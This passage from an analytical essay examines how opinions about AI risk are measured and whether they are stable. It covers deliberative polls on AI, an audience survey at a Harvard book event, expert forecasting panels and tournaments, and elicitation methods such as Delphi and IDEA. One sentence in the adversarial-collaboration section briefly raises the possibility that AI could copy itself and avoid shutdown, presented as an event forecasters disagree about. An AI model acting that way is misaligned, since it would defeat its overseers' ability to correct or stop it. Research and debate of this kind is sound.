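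Knowledge made more difference. On four of the five topics, people who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved further in the group's overall direction than people who got none right, by about 7% to 11% of the scale. But these scores are only a rough measure of learning, because they include what people already knew when they arrived.

Fishkin and colleagues credit the design, in which moderators raise arguments from both sides, nobody votes in front of the group, and participants give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire. *Deliberative Distortions* likewise stresses that polarisation in small groups depends on how organisers set up the discussion. The Manchester result therefore doesn't refute what Sunstein says about groups that form naturally. Random assignment had made the twenty groups fairly similar to one another at the start, unlike online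 communities and circles of friends.

### Who writes the briefing, and who comes?

Even a fair discussion can be skewed by slanted briefing materials. For America in One Room, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the materials. Participants moved left on four of the five subjects but right on the economy, which makes a uniform political bias in the materials unlikely, though the briefing on each subject could have had its own bias. Fishkin and colleagues add that in earlier experiments, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

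That last reply is weaker than it looks. Moderators take their agenda from the arguments in the briefing, so a slanted selection could still influence opinions through the discussion. The agreement between the eight energy polls doesn't rule out bias either, since all of them could have shared it. A better test would have two independent committees each write a briefing, then randomly assign half the sample to each briefing. This would be especially useful for AI risk, where specialists disagree about which arguments deserve to be taken seriously.

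The other worry is that the people who attended may not have been representative. The 301 who went to Manchester were about a third of those interviewed and about a quarter of the original sample, which included people who refused the interview. They differed significantly from the interviewees who stayed at home on 14 of 102 items, when about five would be expected by chance. Most of the differences were small, but attendees were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer to five of the eight factual questions.

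So the participants' opinions at the start were close to the public's. That doesn't show that everyone else would have changed their minds in the same way, because people who accept an invitation to discuss crime for a weekend may be more open to persuasion. Online events can lose even more people. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups of a deliberative poll on AI completed the final survey.

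### Truer, or only different?

Luskin and colleagues claim only that opinions are better informed after deliberation than before. In Manchester, the share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. That fact is relevant to whether Britain should imprison more people, but someone chose to show participants such facts. Luskin and colleagues concede that opinion might shift back if people learned still more.

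For a policy preference, a "truer" opinion can only mean one closer to what a person would want, given their own values, if they knew all the relevant facts. Nobody can observe that opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) nevertheless uses opinion shifts in deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence their users, on the grounds that many people consider this kind of influence beneficial. Agreement with a deliberative poll could show that a model influences people much as a fair discussion does, but not that either one brings them closer to what they would want if fully informed.

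In principle, it is easier to test whether discussion improves forecasts, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. But the deliberative polls above were mainly about policy, so they provide little evidence about whether a weekend of discussion would improve anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

### Forums on chatbots, agents and glasses

Most deliberative polls on AI come from Fishkin's group at Stanford and Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide chatbots. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers an October 2024 forum on how AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, should interact with people and personalise their services.

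The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares answers from ten national samples in its report on a third forum, held in November 2025. In every sample, the share of people who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation, by between 1 and 12 points. In the United States, it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. If the two US samples are comparable, the share before deliberation fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, more than it rose during either year's discussions.

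The 2025 forum was about wearable AI, and 319 Americans took part by video. The table shows some of their answers before and after.

| Statement about AI glasses | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should always process my surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| They should capture only when I direct them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
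| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% | 11% → 3% |
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → 0% |

Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose by 18 points, while support fell by only 2, "don't know" answers by 9 and answers in the middle of the scale by 6. On that question, deliberation seems to have given opinions to people who had none, or only weak ones, more than it changed supporters' minds. We would expect this if many first answers about unfamiliar products are close to non-attitudes. But on the question about having no rules, support fell by a third.

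A fall in "don't know" answers can also make a policy's popularity seem to rise more than it did. Support for letting governments decide rose by 7 percentage points, but the average rating on the eleven-point scale rose only from 4.1 to 4.3, which could be due to chance.

The lab had a control group that answered both surveys, but the report compares the two groups only before the event, so readers can't tell how much of any shift would have happened anyway. Participants learned what terms such as "frontier AI" mean, with correct answers rising from 51% to 79%, but only 13% could say what data language models use, about the same as before. 20% agreed that the automated discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group, whereas in America in One Room, more than 90% strongly disagreed with a similar statement about their human moderators.

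A separate forum that month brought together 503 people from the United States and India, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies taking part. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages, so the size of any shift is unclear.

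Participants in these forums discussed how companies should design products, and companies with a stake in the answers helped run the forums. No deliberative poll on human extinction or AI welfare seems to exist yet.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly chosen people, but they write joint recommendations instead of answering a second questionnaire. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 residents agreed on 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The subjects they covered included work, education, cybercrime and the labelling of human creations.

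Joint proposals show what a group could accept after discussion, not how many members changed their minds or how strongly they agreed. Forty people are also too few to estimate public opinion well, since even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points on a yes-or-no vote.

Some projects address AI risk more closely. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) presents the consensus of a group that studied the dangers of AI together for five weeks. Its first recommendation concerns the water and energy that data centres use. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for an assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly, which is still only a proposal, would have to discuss catastrophic risk directly.

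### An audience at Harvard

The best-documented case of people changing their minds about extinction from AI is a book event. In March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event.

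Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares call the conversation "two-sided" but acknowledge that it had a single speaker with one perspective. In a deliberative poll, an expert who thought the risk was small would have answered Soares.

Of about 180 people at the event, 89 completed surveys both before and after it. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

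The starting figure is far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave on a similar question in the AI Impacts survey. This may be partly because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The answer options may also have raised the figure. The middle option was 40–60%, and people who treat a scale as a row of positions, as Slovic and Monahan's clinicians did, would tend to choose an answer near it. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers could write any number.

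Changes depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Random error would produce about as many falls as rises, so it can't explain the result. News can't explain it either, because the surveys were barely an hour apart. But without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. It also can't show whether a sceptical speaker would have moved the same people just as far the other way. Forty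 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the measured shift is larger than the real one.

The pattern by familiarity is suggestive, but only two people in the expert row changed their answer. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might decide that they had known only "a little" before, so the people most impressed by the arguments would end up in the group with the largest shift.

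Confidence rose most among people with little familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive talk can make people more confident even if it is wrong.

Before the event, people who already knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than newcomers. If hearing the case for extinction risk raised estimates permanently, their estimates should have been higher. Either the effect wears off, as the changes in policy opinions did after America in One Room, or people who read further also find counterarguments that lower their estimates again. Surveying the same audience a year later would show whether the newcomers' estimates had fallen back.

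## Do experts keep their views, and do the views prove right?

The Harvard study followed its audience for about an hour, while the Forecasting Research Institute has followed experts for months at a time, once while paying them to persuade one another. Some of those experts' forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

A changed answer can be a good sign when the interviews are months apart, because AI moves so quickly that an expert who gave identical forecasts in 2025 and 2026 may have ignored the news. Anyone who re-interviews AI experts therefore has to work out whether a changed answer reflects learning or random variation.

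### Learning and noise

Suppose, as in Achen's model, that each answer is a person's real opinion plus a random error, e. Between two surveys, opinions shift by an amount d that everybody shares and an amount u that differs from person to person. Then

change in a person's answer = d + u + (e₂ − e₁)

Over many people, differences in individual learning (u) and errors in the answers (e) average out, so the average change in stated views is a fair estimate of the shared change (d). The variance of the changes is var(u) + 2 × var(e), and two surveys aren't enough to tell how much of it comes from individual learning and how much from noise.

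A third survey helps separate learning from noise. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't tell which way she will revise next, because if she could, she would revise now. Her real revisions in successive periods should therefore be uncorrelated. But an answer that is too high by accident in the second survey adds a rise before it and a fall after it, so the covariance between successive changes is −var(e), where e is the noise in one answer. Each change includes noise from two answers, so if changes have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.4, noise accounts for 0.8 of the variance and learning for 0.2. The method understates noise if people learn too slowly, since they then revise in the same direction several times.

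Surveys that draw a new sample each time can't separate real changes of view from noise, even when their results agree. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), combined forecasts from 289 researchers into a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, nearly the same date as AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning one panel repeatedly may help to distinguish real updating from noise. It would be simpler to ask part of the panel again after a week, because nearly all the changes in their answers would be noise.

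### Nine months on one panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose question on vote shares is disputed, offers the best chance to try this. In summer 2025, panelists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They divided their probability among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and compared each group's average expected level.

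| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that.

Staying within one point does not necessarily mean a view is stable, because one point is the distance from credit cards to electricity. The expected level also moves slowly, because it is an average over everything a person thinks possible. Someone who shifts 20 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 9, a considerable change of mind, raises their expected level by only 0.4. They would have to shift more than 50 percentage points that way to leave the one-point band.

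If the changes follow a bell curve, the shares above and below the band imply a standard deviation of about 0.88. The correlation between the two surveys is then

r = 1 − 0.88² / (2 × SD²)

where SD is the standard deviation of forecasts across people in a single survey. With an SD of 1.5 levels, the correlation would be 0.83, and the panel would look very steady. With an SD of 1 it would be 0.61, and with an SD of 0.63 it would be about zero. In that last case, 74% of panelists would stay within a point even if nobody's second answer had anything to do with their first. Publishing the correlation would show which case is closest to the truth. A shift that everybody shares doesn't affect it, so general learning about AI would not make the panel look unreliable.

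The rise in the experts' average is probably real. The panel has 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts, and chance would rarely move the average of that many people by more than about 0.12. It is harder to tell whether the experts were responding to evidence, since a change of mood in the field would look the same. The comparison also leaves out at least a quarter of the panel, who did not complete both surveys.

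The institute also reports that the share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Small changes of view can add to that increase, which looks more dramatic than a rise of 0.20. For example, an expert who gives Level 7 a 36% chance and Level 8 a 35% chance can switch to Level 8 by moving one percentage point from Level 7 to Level 8.

Repeating a question in the same words can't reveal a bias in the wording, because the bias affects both answers. A split-ballot experiment, which gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups, could reveal it, but the institute doesn't seem to have published one on this panel. The examples for each level would be a good first thing to vary. The institute's summaries have illustrated Level 9 with both agriculture and the printing press, and panelists might find it easier to believe that AI will match the printing press.

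### Prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument would change experts' minds. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams that discussed and wrote up their reasons. Rose Hadshar, who described the AI results with the institute, says it gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

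Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The table shows the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill everybody, or all but 5,000 people, by each date.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
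| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median is eight times as high as the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times as high for 2030, but the spread within each group is far wider. In the tournament's data for 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. Some of that range may mean little, since few people can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion. Still, the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is the median of a very divided group.

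People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates. The medians for 2100 were 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This would be a reason to trust lower estimates if skill at predicting others' forecasts predicts accuracy over decades, but nobody knows whether it does. Superforecasters' advantage on this measure also came from predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small circle who often discuss forecasts. A person with unusual views who assumes that others share them will score badly even if those views are right.

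The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and the two sides were about as far apart after four months of discussion as before. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may see the world as more fragile in general, or they may tend to give higher numbers whatever the risk.

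The groups differed less over priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. So two people whose probability estimates differ by a factor of eight may still want similar things done.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more structure. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, met eleven "concerned" specialists, whom the project's funder and the effective altruism community had suggested. They read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant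 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so they seem to have responded to news during the study.

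Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Beliefs about how capable AI will become do not explain much of it either. The median probability given to AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next, and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is therefore about whether disaster would come this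 century and whether it would involve extinction or collapse.

The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. An opponent could not correct either starting point by looking up a fact about AI.

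### Firm, entrenched or badly debated?

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the tournament may have failed to converge because people look for evidence that confirms their views, rather than sifting it methodically, when they don't risk embarrassment from a wrong forecast. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how high others' long-term forecasts would be.

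That pattern has an innocent explanation too. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would sincerely give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. Perfect reasoners could also fail to converge. By Bayes' rule, raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 25% would take evidence about 330 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Evidence twice as likely in a safe world would lower a concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 14%, still far above the sceptic's 0.10%. Arguments that both sides had already heard would not change either estimate.

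Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one doubted that they had ever changed their mind in a comment thread where people reply days apart. Another said they waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who remained may have been an unusual group.

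The later collaboration fixed several of these faults and participants' views still changed little, so the format is unlikely to be the main cause. The views seem firm, in that argument rarely shifts them, but it is harder to judge whether they are also entrenched. For both groups, one of the most informative events was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Participants may simply follow their peers, or they may reasonably infer that something important has happened when people they trust change their minds.

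We can be more confident that the groups' views were firm than that each member's were, because neither study reports how closely each person's first and last answers agreed.

### Forecasts that events have settled

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

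| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four questions depend on how fast language models improve, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They therefore favour the experts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent.

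The experts may also just expect technology to move fast. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also made larger errors than superforecasters on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The climate specialists were different people from the AI specialists, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of special insight.

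Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

People who forecast AI as a hobby or for a living have been somewhat better at predicting benchmark results. The AI Digest, which runs an AI newsletter, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed them. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

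| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
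| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and less accurate about AI's effects on the world. That seems fair, although they predicted only a little over half of the actual rise on Cybench. Part of the error on revenue came from a starting figure that was months out of date. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. They overestimated public concern, much as the people most worried about AI in the tournament overestimated how worried others were.

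The expert panel may be too cautious again. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

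### Twenty-seven years or three

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize each. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by about 2050.

It took three. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Then, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as "found with Anthropic's Claude".

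Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

The researchers' 50% chance within 27 years left some chance for the first three, about 7% on the simplest gamma curve, and events with a 7% chance do happen. The question was also about what AI could do, and a strict reader might not count the Riemann proof. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, guided Claude for months. The Navier-Stokes result is less open to that objection. But the survey covered dozens of tasks, and judging it by its most spectacular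 miss exaggerates the error. A fair test would score every task, including those that AI still can't do.

The expert panel answered a similar question much later, in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert said 60% by 2040, while a quarter of experts said 30% or less. The median expert will do fairly well on a yes-or-no score, but the same forecast looks poor on timing. Spread evenly over the years, a 60% chance by 2040 implies only about 4% for the first year, yet it happened in roughly a year.

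### From benchmarks to extinction

Forecasters' short-term accuracy does little to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

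These results don't prove skill is irrelevant. A few dozen questions measure skill poorly, and noisy measurements make correlations look weaker than they are. In the experiment on forecasting formats, accuracy scores from two surveys correlated at only 0.26 when people gave probabilities. If the tournament's scores were that unreliable and its risk estimates had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.2. With at most 169 participants, chance could make the observed correlation much smaller still.

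The larger difficulty is that benchmarks measure what AI can do, while the chance of extinction also depends on whether capable AI would be dangerous and how well people would respond. The experts' better record on benchmarks therefore gives little support to their view of the danger. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225%, their earlier figure for AI alone, to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. By these estimates, even if their misses on benchmarks convinced superforecasters that such AI was certain by 2070, they would only about quadruple their forecast, to a sixth of the experts' figure.

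A near-term event can favour one side only if the two sides gave it different probabilities and it bears on the danger itself. One of the best candidates from the adversarial collaboration was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if they did not.

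Neither side can expect its forecast to change much on average, because a consistent forecast already allows for both outcomes. In one of the institute's examples, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate must rise to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The institute calculated that learning the evaluators' verdict would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

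## Which methods give more stable answers?

Arguments and news did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides of the adversarial collaboration. Better methods may still make each person's answers less noisy, though for most of these methods, the evidence that they improve accuracy or honesty is stronger than the evidence that they improve stability. Some require only a few extra questions, while others take weeks of experts' time.

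### Cheap changes to a questionnaire

The cheapest change is to replace agree-disagree statements with item-specific questions, such as "How likely is it that...?" A polling firm that does this can't compare its new results with its old ones unless it keeps giving the old version to a random part of the sample for a year or two.

Averaging answers to several questions on one subject is more reliable than asking a single question, but it takes more interview time. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three questions that each have a reliability of 0.5 give an average with a reliability of 0.75, and ten give 0.91, so the first few extra questions help most. The questions must all measure the same thing. An average of one question about jobs and another about extinction might be stable but would be hard to interpret.

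Giving opposed wordings to random halves of a sample does not reduce precision if the analyst averages the halves. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is still about three points for that average, but about six for the difference between the halves. A survey of this size would almost certainly detect the 12-point gap that acquiescence produced on one online platform, but could easily miss the 5-point gap on another.

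An explicit "no opinion" option reduces invented answers, as the experiments with obscure bills showed, but it doesn't seem to make the remaining answers more stable. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments on the option and found that answers were at least as consistent over time without it. People chose "no opinion" more often late in a survey and when they were making little effort, so some of them probably had opinions they didn't bother to work out.

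Another way to find weak opinions is to ask everyone for an answer, then ask how sure they are and how much the subject matters to them. An analyst can then check whether the result holds among people who are sure or who care. Converse found that people who cared about an issue gave steadier answers, which is a good reason to ask about importance. Certainty is a less dependable guide, since the audience at Harvard became more certain after an hour with a single speaker.

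The only direct way to measure stability is to interview the same people again. Re-interviewing 200 randomly chosen respondents after two or three weeks would estimate a correlation of 0.65 between their first and second answers to within about 0.08. The second answers also improve the estimates. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, cite research showing that the average of a person's repeated estimates is better than their first, especially when more time has passed between them.

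### The Delphi method

Researchers can use more demanding methods with experts than with the public. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks, run between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk could cause over the next five years. In later rounds they saw other experts' reasons and charts of the panel's answers, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

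On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations took no additional measures. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

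The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in to save time, so an expert who clicked straight through would appear to have a stable opinion. The final ratings may well be better considered than the first ones, but they can't show how many experts would have given the same ratings again on a blank questionnaire.

Agreement between experts is also different from stability. Saeri and colleagues counted experts' ratings of a group's vulnerability to a risk as a consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Ratings with a median of 5, the top of the scale, met this standard 81% of the time, compared with only 14% for ratings with a median of 3.

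The scale may explain part of that contrast. Suppose experts' underlying opinions have a standard deviation of one point in both cases. If the opinions centre on 3, only 38% of experts will answer 3. If they centre on 5.5, 84% will answer 5, because 5 is the highest answer on the scale. A direct test of stability would put the same questions to two separate panels and compare their final answers.

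### Ranges, workshops and test questions

The IDEA protocol adds a structured discussion to the Delphi method. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". As Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, each expert first studies a question alone and gives four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
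3. a best guess
4. how sure the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two.

Asking for the extremes first discourages people from anchoring on their best guess. For the chance of a single event, experts skip the fourth number. After giving their first estimates, the experts see one another's and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up different readings of the question without pushing for consensus. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates.

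The protocol has done well on questions whose answers researchers could check. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, discussion improved accuracy, and the most valuable experts could be identified by their past performance on similar questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend the protocol for questions of fact, not for value judgments.

It is slow, however. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the questioning takes another two to six weeks. Hemming and colleagues advise asking at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range, a confidence level and a reason, for a single model of ransomware attacks. At the recommended pace, that would take about three days.

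Experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow. Ranges that people are 80% sure contain the truth typically do so less than half the time, according to Welsh and Begg. Their alternative starts with a range wide enough to hold any reasonable answer. The person repeatedly judges which of two computer-selected values from that range is closer to the truth, and says how sure they are. These answers gradually rule out parts of the range. In four experiments, this method greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses than direct questions did. Comparisons might also help with extinction risk, since people's rankings of dangers have been much steadier than their numerical estimates.

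The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, goes further in seeking agreement. Experts make individual judgments, compare them in a workshop, and then agree on what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. This gives decision-makers one set of probabilities, but it can hide unresolved disagreement. For example, it is hard to say what an impartial observer of the adversarial collaboration would have concluded.

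Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the researchers already know. For each question, experts usually give the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should and the ranges aren't too wide to be useful. The range between the 5% and 95% values should contain the truth 90% of the time, so a good expert's ranges should miss it about twice in 20 questions. An expert whose ranges miss it ten times may get no weight.

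In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on questions they had held back from the scoring, and it did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. But a more accurate method can be less stable. If two of twelve equally noisy experts receive all the weight, the random error in the combined answer is about 2.4 times as large as with equal weights.

A bigger obstacle for AI risk is finding suitable test questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so asking people to predict benchmark scores may not show whose risk estimates are more reliable. For AI welfare, there are no test questions on the central issue.

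Since expert panels are expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's ratings and had a positive bias. A simulated panel could give extremely repeatable answers, particularly if its members were all copies of one model, but this repeatability would not be evidence that human experts agree.

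### Breaking a risk into steps

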